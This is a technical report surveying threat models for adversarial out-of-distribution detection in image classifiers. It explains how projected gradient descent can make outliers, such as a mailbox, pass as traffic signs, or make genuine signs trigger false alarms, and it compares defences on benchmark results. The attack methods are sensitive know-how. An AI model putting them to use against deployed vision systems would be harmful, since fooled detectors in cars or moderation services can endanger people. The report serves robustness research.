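# Threat models for adversarial out-of-distribution detection

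## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and what must a threat model for it specify?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model resembles the model's training data. An ordinary image classifier divides a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of classes and returns the most likely one, even when none of them fits. An OOD detector adds the option of rejecting the input, so that a person or a fallback system can deal with it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). The usual way of testing detectors, which treats one existing dataset as normal and takes the outliers from another, also goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel.

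Such tests normally use outliers that nobody has tampered with. When an attacker alters the inputs, the test needs a threat model, a precise statement of what the attacker may do and what counts as success.

*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with traffic signs. A car has a classifier f that recognises signs and a detector g that checks each camera image first. g should accept an image of a stop sign and pass it to f, but reject an image of a mailbox, because f has no class for mailboxes and would label it as a sign. An attacker can alter the mailbox until g accepts it, or alter the stop sign until g rejects it.

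The mailbox is an outlier because of its label, whatever it looks like. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) requires that the labels of OOD images do not overlap with those of the training data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry dog is still a dog, so by the same rule the blurry photograph remains an in-distribution (ID) input for a classifier with a class for dogs.

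### From a score to a decision

A detector gives each input a number, the OOD score g(x), and rejects the input when the score exceeds a threshold τ. The simplest score uses the classifier's own output. Suppose the classifier f has four classes: stop, yield, no entry and speed limit. Its raw outputs, called logits, might be 8, 2, 1 and 1 for a clear photograph of a stop sign. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, so the top class gets a probability of 0.996. For the mailbox, the logits might be 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, and the top probability is 0.30, only slightly above the 0.25 that a uniform output would give.

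Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses a low maximum softmax probability as a sign of an outlier. If g(x) is 1 minus this probability, the stop sign scores 0.004 and the mailbox 0.70. With τ at 0.5, the detector accepts the stop sign and rejects the mailbox.

The probability itself is a poor guide to whether an input resembles the classifier's training data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it assigned an average probability of 91% to its chosen digit. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities. Detection therefore depends on the order of the scores and on where the threshold is set. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) describes how developers set the threshold in practice, using only normal inputs and choosing a value that accepts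 a high fraction of them.

Liu and colleagues' own score is the energy, −log Σ exp(fᵢ(x)) over the logits fᵢ, with higher values more outlying. The stop sign above has an energy of about −8.0 and the mailbox about −2.4. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the softmax probabilities, so energy reflects the overall size of the logits and softmax doesn't. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a normal image and an outlier had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Some classes get larger logits in general, which biases the energy score. *TriScore* (2026) addresses this bias. A third option is the Mahalanobis-distance score, which Lee, Lee and colleagues proposed in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018). It measures how far the input's internal features lie from the nearest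 class average, after adjusting for how those features vary together.

These scores are post-hoc, meaning a developer can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) introduced outlier exposure, which instead changes the training by showing the classifier a large set of auxiliary outliers and penalising it whenever its output on them departs from uniform. The auxiliary set must be disjoint from the test outliers, so any improvement has to carry over to kinds of outlier that were not in the training data.

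When a detector's score is computed from f, the detector and the classifier use the same network, so an attacker can affect both with a single change to the input. For example, if a small change to the mailbox image raised its stop-sign logit from 1.2 to 5.2, the top probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.96 and g(x) would fall to 0.04. The detector would accept the image, and the classifier would confidently mislabel it as a stop sign.

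### Two ways of grading a detector

Suppose twenty normal images pass through the detector. Eighteen score 0.05, one scores 0.30, and one, a badly lit sign, scores 0.65. Four outliers score 0.10, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal input. The four outliers and twenty normal images here form 80 pairs. The outlier at 0.10 scores higher than eighteen normal images, the one at 0.50 scores higher than nineteen, and the other two score higher than all twenty, so the AUROC is 77/80, or 96%. Guessing gives 50%, but an attacker can push the AUROC below that. If he lowered all four outliers' scores to 0.01, it would be 0%.

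FPR95 is the percentage of outliers a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal images, so lower is better. Accepting nineteen of the twenty normal images puts the threshold τ at 0.30. One outlier in four scores below τ, so FPR95 is 25%.

One of these measures can improve while the other gets worse. Liu and colleagues replaced softmax probability with energy in a classifier of small photographs. With pictures of house numbers as the outliers, FPR95 improved from 48.49% to 35.59%, but AUROC worsened from 91.89% to 90.96%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including many that no one would use. The detector in a car uses only one threshold, so an attacker only needs to get past that one.

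Published FPR95 figures also need care because papers define the metric in two ways. Liu and colleagues report the share of outliers accepted when the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs, which is the definition this report uses from here on. Hendrycks and colleagues report the share of normal inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. On the invented scores, catching at least 95% of four outliers means catching all of them. The threshold then drops just below 0.10, and two of the twenty normal images raise a false alarm. The same detector on the same images therefore has an FPR95 of 25% under the first definition and 10% under the second, although its AUROC is 96% in both cases.

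The direction of the score varies too. For example, *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) uses a score that is high for normal inputs, so an attacker who wants the mailbox accepted would maximise that score but minimise g.

### Near and far outliers

Measured detection performance depends heavily on which outliers the tester chose. The standard example uses CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. CIFAR-100 has a hundred other classes photographed in much the same way, and some closely resemble those in CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of CIFAR-100's pickup trucks, which are similar to CIFAR-10's trucks. SVHN, by contrast, consists of house numbers cropped from street-view images.

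Yang and colleagues call outliers near-OOD if only their meaning differs from the training data, and far-OOD if their appearance also clearly differs. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 as near-OOD and SVHN as far-OOD, and recent work such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) keeps that grouping. By Yang and colleagues' definition, a mailbox would be near-OOD if the car's own camera filmed it on the same street and in the same light as the signs.

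The boundary between near and far outliers is not firm. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied to sort by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues group its outlier sets by how hard they are to detect in practice. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) sorts dataset pairs by how readily a classifier confuses the outliers with its own classes, and by that measure CIFAR-10 against SVHN falls on the border between near and far.

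Detectors can also miss images that are far from the training distribution. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, a detector using the maximum softmax probability accepted 48% of SVHN images in Liu and colleagues' tests and about 68% in those of Lee and colleagues, who used a different network. All of these results are for unmodified images, so a detector may already make many mistakes before anyone attacks it.

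### Norms, ε-balls and projected gradient descent

A computer represents the mailbox photograph as a list of numbers, x. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, another list of the same length, and submits x + δ.

A norm measures the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Two perturbations can rank in opposite order under the two norms. Shifting every value in the image by 8/255 has an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 has a norm of 1 on both measures.

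The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation δ may have, and the ε-ball around x is the set of all images within that distance of x. Chen and colleagues also require x + δ to be a valid image, with every value in the permitted range.

Within the ball the attacker has to search, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for classifiers. In the ℓ∞ case it starts from a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of a loss L, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. It keeps only the sign of each entry, moves every value by a fixed step α in that direction, and returns any value that has left the ball to the edge. Then it repeats. As a formula,

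xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))),

where Π is the return to the allowed set, the "projection" of the name. Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale and a budget of 8, so that it may range from 92 to 108. Suppose that the random start puts it at 105, the step is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value goes to 107, then to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108.

In an attack on a classifier, the loss L measures how wrong the predicted label is. To attack a detector, the attacker replaces L with an objective that shifts the OOD score. For softmax-based detectors, Chen and colleagues perturb an outlier to reduce the entropy of the classifier's output, which moves the output away from uniform and towards high confidence in one class. They perturb a normal input to push the output towards uniform.

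PGD finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they granted that isolated, worse points could exist. Their experiments concerned classification loss, so a tester would have to check whether each detector's OOD score behaves the same way. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe the error their attacks measure as a lower bound on the true worst-case error.

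### The choices in a threat model

Mądry and colleagues could define the "attack model" for a plain classifier as little more than a set of permitted perturbations. A system with a detector has more parts and can fail in more ways, so that set alone is not enough. Its threat model must specify six things.

1. Which inputs does the attacker perturb? It may be the mailbox, the stop sign, or both. If a test perturbs only outliers, a detector can do well by treating the perturbation itself as the mark of an outlier, and the test will never reveal that it also rejects every slightly altered stop sign.

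2. Which component must fail? Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey, distinguish attacks that make the detector accept an outlier, attacks that make it reject a normal input, and attacks on the classifier. They use the term "unified robustness" for methods that handle both adversarial and OOD inputs. In their main definition, f must withstand perturbed normal inputs, but g has to be right only on clean images. A system could meet that definition in full and still accept a perturbed mailbox.

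3. What does the attacker know? In a white-box attack he has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack he does not have them. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier kept an accuracy of 46% under their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% under black-box ones, so the same network can look considerably safer if the tester assumes a less informed opponent.

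4. Where may the attacker start? Most evaluations hand him a particular test image. PGD's random start does not loosen this much, since the starting point lies inside the ball around that image. Someone who can photograph a thousand mailboxes and keep the most promising one, or build a picture from nothing, has far more room.

5. How far may the image move? This takes a norm as well as a number. "Robust at 0.5" could describe a change too faint to notice (in ℓ2, spread over the whole image) or a wrecked picture (in ℓ∞).

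6. What stays true of the input afterwards? Chen and colleagues assume that a permitted perturbation preserves both the meaning of the image and its membership, so that an altered mailbox is still a mailbox and still an outlier. The scoring of the whole test rests on this. If the attacker's changes had in fact turned the picture into a stop sign, accepting it would be correct.

In one possible complete specification for the car, the attacker receives a photograph x of a mailbox and knows every parameter of f and g. He wins if he finds a δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 such that x + δ is a valid image and g(x + δ) ≤ τ, whatever sign f reports. This assumes that no image within 8/255 of a mailbox photograph shows a traffic sign.

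## How does an attacker make an outlier pass as a normal input?

An OOD→ID attack alters an outlier that the detector g rejects, such as a mailbox, until g accepts it. The output of the classifier f has no effect while g rejects the mailbox, but once g accepts it, f has to classify it as a traffic sign, and the car may brake for a stop sign that does not exist.

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, altered 30 harmless images of handwritten digits, clothes and random noise to fool a commercial content-moderation service. They made the service assign every image to each of its four objectionable classes, which included explicit and gory content. Someone who uploaded such images in bulk could keep human moderators busy reviewing harmless content.

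### The attack as a search

Given a rejected outlier x, the attacker looks for a valid image x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) ≤ τ. In practice he minimises g(x + δ) over the ball and checks whether the result falls below the threshold. A tester repeats this for many outliers and reports the share that get through:

Pr over x ~ Q of [ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g(x + δ) ≤ τ ],

where Q is the distribution of test outliers. With ε = 0 and τ set to accept 95% of normal inputs, this is the ordinary FPR95.

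The attacker perturbs only the outliers. The tester sets the threshold using unmodified normal inputs, and computes AUROC by comparing their scores with the lowest score found around each outlier. The search may miss the true minimum, so the worst-case AUROC may be lower than the measured one.

An attacker who only wants some image accepted has no obvious reason to keep it close to the outlier he started with, such as a photo of a mailbox. Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons to limit how much he can change it. He may need to preserve the picture's content, for instance if a logo in the street must still look like that logo while a car reads it as a traffic sign. A limit also lets the tester measure how close the accepted images are to ordinary outliers.

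### Lowering the entropy

To attack detectors that use softmax confidence, Chen and colleagues minimise the entropy of the classifier's output, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is highest, at log K, when all K classes are equally likely, and zero when one class has all the probability, so lowering it makes the classifier more confident about the outlier. They run PGD on H, and each step moves every pixel value in the direction that lowers H.

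The derivative of the entropy H with respect to the logit of class j is −pⱼ(log pⱼ + H). Unless the output is uniform, the derivative is negative for the leading class, so raising that class's logit lowers the entropy. The attack therefore tends to strengthen whichever class is already slightly ahead.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, stop, yield and speed limit, and gives a mailbox image logits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, so the probabilities are 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30. Each of the image's 3,072 values affects only the stop-sign logit, and changing one value from 0 to 1 moves this logit by 0.05, up for some values and down for others. The budget is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. For simplicity, assume the attack starts from the original image and no value reaches 0 or 1. Each step moves every value in the direction that raises the stop-sign logit, which adds 3,072 × 0.05 × 2/255, or about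 1.20, to it.

| Step | Stop-sign logit | Stop-sign probability | Entropy | g(x), 1 minus top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 2.61 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 3.81 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 5.02 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

A detector with τ at 0.5 accepts the image after one step, and even one with τ at 0.05 accepts it after three. A fifth step would change nothing, because every value has already moved as far as the budget allows, which is at most about 3% of its range. The attack works because thousands of tiny effects add up. Real networks, unlike this one, are not linear, so the attacker recomputes the gradient at every step.

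An attacker needs a different objective for each kind of score. In the table, the energy score would also have fallen, from −1.20 to −5.03, because the stop-sign logit rose. But an attack on entropy can also succeed by pushing the other two logits down. Logits of 0.2, −4.8 and −4.9 give the same 0.99 probability, yet the energy rises from −1.20 to −0.21, which makes the image look more like an outlier to an energy detector. A tester who attacks an energy detector through softmax entropy may therefore underestimate how vulnerable the detector is.

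### Why any class will do

The attacker succeeds if any one of the K class probabilities gets high enough, which is never harder than raising the probability of one particular class. An ordinary attack on a classifier also has to overcome the correct class, to which the network usually assigns a high probability, but a mailbox has no correct class among the traffic signs.

Sehwag and colleagues measured how much the choice of target class affects an attack's success. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained on PGD-perturbed normal images, as Mądry and colleagues proposed. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, they could make it assign photographs from another dataset to a randomly chosen class 54.9% of the time, but to the class with the lowest predicted probability only 11.3% of the time. For Gaussian noise, the figures were 87.9% and 7.1%. The random choice excluded the class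 the network already predicted, so an attacker free to choose any class should do at least as well as the higher figures.

An attacker who wants a specific consequence needs the outlier to pass as a particular class. To make a car brake, for example, he needs the model to classify a mailbox as a stop sign, and a speed limit sign may not help.

### From overconfidence to attacks

Work on this threat model grew out of a worry about overconfidence. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number α pushes a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%. These networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and they divide the input space into finitely many regions. Inside each region, the logits are linear functions of the input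 plus a constant. As α grows, the scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to α. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of α, then at α = 20 it is about 10, and the top class is some 22,000 times as likely as the runner-up. The proof assumes only the mild condition that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values cannot exceed 1. They therefore searched within the range of valid images. They used noise as outliers, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, and then smoothing the result. They perturbed the noise by at most 0.3 in ℓ∞ norm and left the normal test images unchanged.

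On CIFAR-10, the attack cut an ordinary network's AUROC from 82.7% to 3.5%. Training on unperturbed noise raised the AUROC without an attack to 100%, but the AUROC under attack was still only 3.2%. The proposed method, ACET, trains the network to be uncertain at the worst point that PGD can find around each noise image. The resulting network kept an AUROC of 99.9% under a longer attack than the one used in training, with no loss of classification accuracy.

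Noise is a convenient starting point because it has no content to destroy, whereas a perturbation budget of 0.3 would ruin a photograph. Starting from noise also limits what the result shows, because ACET's robustness around noise did not improve detection of realistic near-OOD images. On unmodified CIFAR-100 images, its AUROC was 85.2%, compared with 85.6% for the ordinary network.

Hein and colleagues also perturbed CIFAR-10 test images, but they hoped the detector would reject them. Rejecting them would be an error under the convention that Chen and colleagues later adopted.

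### Attacks from photographs

Sehwag and colleagues defined the attacker explicitly and allowed attacks to start from real images as well as noise. They perturbed outliers from five sources towards random classes, limiting the ℓ∞ perturbation to 8/255 or 16/255, and tested two detectors for CIFAR-10. They set the detection threshold to accept 95% of clean normal images.

The first detector, ODIN, sharpens the contrast between normal inputs and outliers by rescaling the softmax and slightly adjusting each input. Before the attack, it caught more than 78% of every outlier set. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, it accepted between 68.8% and 81.6% of the perturbed images as normal, depending on their source, and with 16/255 it accepted at least 97.4%. Gaussian noise was the exception, with 4.2% accepted at the larger budget, but with another network architecture ODIN accepted almost all of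 the noise.

The second detector used a classifier trained to give uniform outputs on synthetic outliers, and it accepted at most 47.5%. The acceptance rate did not approach 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the budget. An attacker with no budget limit could submit a normal image, so the attack must have been missing solutions that exist, and the low rate is weak evidence of even partial robustness. They suspect that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information.

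Their tests also showed that defending a classifier against attacks on normal images does not protect it against attacks that start from outliers. The adversarially trained classifier described above had been trained only on the space around normal images. Attacks that started from CIFAR-10 images fooled it 22.9% of the time, less than half the rate for attacks that started from photographs from elsewhere.

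### Certified detection

An attack can fail because the detector is robust or because the attack is weak. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, addressed this by computing an upper limit on the classifier's confidence anywhere in the ball around an outlier. They used interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of possible values through the network. If two inputs to a unit lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and between 0.1 and 0.3, and the unit multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer limits the gap between any two logits, which in turn limits the confidence. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the method guaranteed that the classifier could not assign any CIFAR-10 class a confidence above 22.7%, where a uniform output would give each class 10%.

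Their training method, GOOD, minimises this limit around auxiliary outliers. The normal images are again clean. The ℓ∞ budgets are 0.3 for handwritten digits, 0.03 for SVHN and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The table gives their results in percent, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. The true worst case for each method lies between the values in the last two columns.

| Training method | Accuracy | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
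|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| ACET, retrained on natural images | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD, on the easiest 80% of outliers | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, on all outliers | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% is below chance, but still better than what outlier exposure achieves under attack. ACET does best against the attack that was tested, but a stronger attack could lower its score much further. Applying GOOD to every auxiliary outlier damages clean detection because the auxiliary set still contains some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, and forcing low confidence around those pictures also lowers confidence on normal images. GOOD works far better when the two datasets are easier to tell apart. Its guaranteed AUROC was 98.1% with SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

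Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that an attack can fail because it has no gradient to follow, which makes the detector look robust. The entropy derivative above is zero when the output is exactly uniform, and a network trained to be uncertain on outliers may give uniform output across a whole region. On handwritten digits, a random start of size 0.3 often landed in such a region, so they started closer to the original image and raised its contrast to recover a gradient. They also reused the best attack images found against other networks. Without this step, some detectors would have looked much more robust than they were.

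*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) improves on the trade-off in *GOOD*, reporting certified detection with almost no loss of accuracy or clean detection performance.

### Training on the hard outliers

*ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) also tests on clean normal inputs and worst-case outliers, but uses a wider range of attacks. The first adds a small ℓ∞ perturbation to the outlier. The second applies 15 types of natural corruption at five levels of severity, and the attacker submits whichever of the 75 corrupted versions has the lowest OOD score. The third combines corruption with an ℓ∞ perturbation.

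ATOM adds an outlier class to the classifier and uses that class's probability as the OOD score. Before each round of training, it draws 400,000 auxiliary outliers, sorts them by score and selects 100,000 from near the low end, where the current detector is least sure. For CIFAR-10, it skips the lowest eighth, which may contain near-copies of normal images. It then uses PGD to perturb half of the outliers in each training batch.

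With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the following shares of outliers got through at 95% acceptance of normal images, averaged over six outlier datasets:

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ attack | Corruption | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 3.66% | 99.94% | 56.25% | 99.99% |
| ACET | 12.28% | 74.45% | 66.93% | 96.88% |
| ATOM | 1.69% | 20.55% | 25.26% | 38.89% |

Both parts of the method matter. Choosing outliers at random raised the figure for the ℓ∞ attack from 20.55% to 44.31%, and leaving out perturbed outliers raised it to 99.90%.

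ACET had looked almost perfect around noise, but in these tests it accepted most perturbed photographs. ROWL, a training method by Sehwag and colleagues, accepted 99.98%. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ATOM accepted 38.72% of outliers under the ℓ∞ attack and 93.15% under corruption. ATOM's training never perturbs normal images, and later evaluations that perturbed them found it fragile.

### Do large pretrained models solve the problem?

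The networks in these studies were small by later standards. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) tested whether scale had removed the weakness by attacking a large Vision Transformer, an image network pretrained on a much bigger dataset and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Before the attack, the network separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 97.98% using Mahalanobis distance as the score, above a human benchmark of about 96%.

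Fort left the normal images clean and perturbed 128 outliers by at most 1/255. He tried several detection scores, including relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole from the distance to the nearest class. Another detector used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each image with the names of the normal and outlying classes.

| Outliers | Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
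|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (near) | Maximum softmax probability | 94.28% | 27.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (near) | Mahalanobis | 97.98% | 41.33% |
| CIFAR-10 (near) | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11% | 71.84% |
| CIFAR-10 (near) | CLIP with class names | 94.68% | below 10% |
| SVHN (far) | Mahalanobis | 99.40% | 34.47% |
| SVHN (far) | Relative Mahalanobis | 97.19% | 43.22% |

Images of house numbers were easier to detect than CIFAR-10 images when clean, but harder under attack. A good score on clean far-OOD data is therefore not evidence of robustness to attacks on that data, although Fort calls his evidence for a general pattern weak. Averaging two networks' scores helped somewhat. With relative Mahalanobis distance, the pair kept an AUROC of 78.64%, while each network alone fell below 70%.

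These numbers are less alarming if the attacker can alter only the original image. The Transformer takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32-by-32 originals and let the attacker alter the enlarged version, which has 442,368 values to change instead of 3,072. When the attacker could alter only the small original, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 93.11%. The worked example suggests that this is because an ℓ∞ budget allows a small change to every value, so an image with more values allows more changes. The low figures apply to an attacker who controls the image after enlargement, or to a camera that records at full resolution.

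### Reasons for defending only this side

Hein and colleagues say that any classifier should, at a minimum, have low confidence far from the training data. This is a reason to test with perturbed outliers, but not with them alone, because a classifier that gives every class equal probability on every image would meet the requirement and be useless. Adding clean normal images to the test would rule out that classifier, but not a detector that rejects altered stop signs.

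Bitterwolf and colleagues give a practical reason for certifying detection of perturbed outliers, which is that it sacrifices little classification accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 90.1% accuracy, while a network certified against perturbations of normal images, with a slightly smaller perturbation budget, reached only 71.2%. The comparison shows that useful guarantees are possible without a large loss of accuracy, but not that this is the guarantee a car needs. It also leaves out the decline in detecting unperturbed outliers, for which AUROC fell from 92.4% with outlier exposure to 85.6%.

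Chen and colleagues also argue that errors in both directions can have severe consequences, because the harm from a wrongful rejection depends on the fallback. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe low confidence as a signal to call a human or move to a safe state, and with those fallbacks a wrongful rejection may cause only a delay. A car that slows down whenever it is unsure loses some time if it rejects an image of a stop sign, but a car that ignores rejected images drives through the junction.

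The older literature on adversarial training doesn't fully defend normal images against attacks on a detector, because it mostly protects the predicted label, while a detector uses the confidence. Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign until its probabilities are 0.45 for stop, 0.20 for yield, 0.20 for no entry and 0.15 for speed limit. The label is still right, so a test of the classifier counts it as correct. But the OOD score, which is one minus the highest probability, is 0.55, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 rejects the sign.

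## How does an attacker make a normal input trigger a false alarm?

An ID→OOD attack starts from a normal input that the detector g accepts, such as a clear photograph of a stop sign, and alters it until g rejects it. The attacker looks for a valid image x + δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) > τ. A tester who repeats the search for many normal inputs can report the share that trigger a false alarm:

Pr over x ~ P of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of g(x + δ) > τ ],

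where P is the distribution of normal test inputs. With ε = 0 and τ set to accept 95% of them, the share is 5%.

### Pushing the output towards uniform

Chen and colleagues attack detectors that use softmax confidence by running PGD to minimise the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the classifier's output, −(1/K) Σ log pᵢ. This quantity reaches its minimum, log K, when the classifier assigns all K classes equal probability.

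The derivative with respect to the logit of class j is pⱼ − 1/K, so the attack lowers the logit of any class with probability above 1/K and raises the others. If "yield" overtakes "stop" along the way, the attack pushes "yield" down too. If it didn't, the classifier might become confident in the wrong label, and the detector would accept the image.

Maximising the entropy would also lead to a uniform output, but its gradient is smaller at the start of the attack. For the stop sign with logits of 8, 2, 1 and 1, the derivative with respect to the stop-sign logit is about 0.75 for the cross-entropy and −0.03 for the entropy. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the difference does not matter here, but with a very confident classifier the entropy gradient can become smaller than the rounding errors.

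Suppose again that moving any one of the image's 3,072 values across its full range changes the stop-sign logit by 0.05 and leaves the other logits unchanged. The budget is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255.

| Step | Stop-sign logit | Stop-sign probability | g(x), 1 minus top probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 0.996 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 6.80 | 0.986 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 5.59 | 0.954 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 4.39 | 0.862 | 0.138 |
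| 4 | 3.18 | 0.652 | 0.348 |

When the attacker has used up the budget, a detector with τ at 0.30 rejects the sign, but one with τ at 0.5 still accepts it. The mailbox got past a threshold of 0.5 in a single step because its output started out nearly even. A clear stop sign's top logit starts six points above the next one, and the attacker has to remove most of that lead. A badly lit sign with a smaller lead would need a smaller change.

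To trigger a false alarm in an energy detector, the attacker again needs a different objective and has to lower the logits. Making them equal is not enough. Logits of 8, 8, 8 and 8 give a uniform output, but their energy is −9.4, which looks more normal than the original sign's −8.0.

### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm can make a car miss a stop sign, and it may delay or stop other systems. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes a hospital that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are enough for a diagnosis. An attacker who raises the uncertainty for every patient could overload the hospital with unnecessary analysis. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) points out that operators may start to disregard a system whose predictions all look unreliable.

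Chen and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, they were the first to consider altered normal inputs of this kind. This may be true within OOD detection, but not more broadly. *Characterizing and evaluating adversarial examples for Offline Handwritten Signature Verification* (2019) had already described a false-rejection attack, in which a system mistakes a genuine signature for a forgery and locks out a legitimate user.

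A very small change to a normal input can make a classifier reject it. Research on classifiers that can reject inputs has often not counted such rejections as errors, because an altered image is suspicious and rejecting it is considered a valid response. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) tested CCAT, a method for training such classifiers, on handwritten digits with changes of up to 0.4. The classifier rejected only 1.82% of clean digits. Its robust accuracy was 75.50% by the usual measure, which counts only mistakes on clean digits and altered digits that the classifier accepts and mislabels. But for 99.30% of the digits, it rejected some version that differed from the original by no more than 0.02. If those rejections counted as errors, its robust accuracy would be at most 0.70%.

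One proposal is to give each rejection a penalty that shrinks as the perturbation grows, because a classifier should cope with small changes, whereas rejection may be the best available response to large ones. In one version, the penalty for rejecting an image altered by r is (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, and the penalty for a misclassification is 1. With ε = 0.4 and t = 1, the penalty is 0.95 for rejecting a change of 0.02 and 0.25 for rejecting a change of 0.3. This is a sensible way to grade a classifier, but it does not measure harm on the road, because a car that ignores a stop sign is equally dangerous whether the attacker changed the image a little or a lot.

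### An error with two parts

Chen and colleagues count false alarms and accepted outliers together. In this report's notation, their detection error is

½ × ( Pr over x ~ P of [ some allowed δ gives g(x + δ) > τ ] + Pr over x ~ Q of [ some allowed δ gives g(x + δ) ≤ τ ] ),

where Q is the distribution of outliers and the allowed perturbations are those assumed to preserve the image's meaning and membership. If an attacker can trigger false alarms on 10% of normal images and get 30% of outliers accepted, the error is 20%. A detector that accepts everything has an error of 50%, and so does one that rejects everything. The formula gives the two mistakes equal weight, although a real car may see far more of one kind of image than the other, and the two mistakes may not do equal harm.

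Their attack uses ten PGD steps and a budget of 1/255, which is the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store. They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a German dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over six outlier datasets. ALOE, their defence, trains the classifier on perturbed normal images and perturbed auxiliary outliers.

| Detector | Traffic signs, clean | Traffic signs, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
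|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 98.45 | 73.27 | 91.61 | 10.34 |
| ODIN | 98.81 | 75.41 | 93.92 | 28.45 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.29 | 70.45 | 88.53 | 32.54 |
| Outlier exposure | 99.92 | 96.09 | 98.54 | 25.13 |
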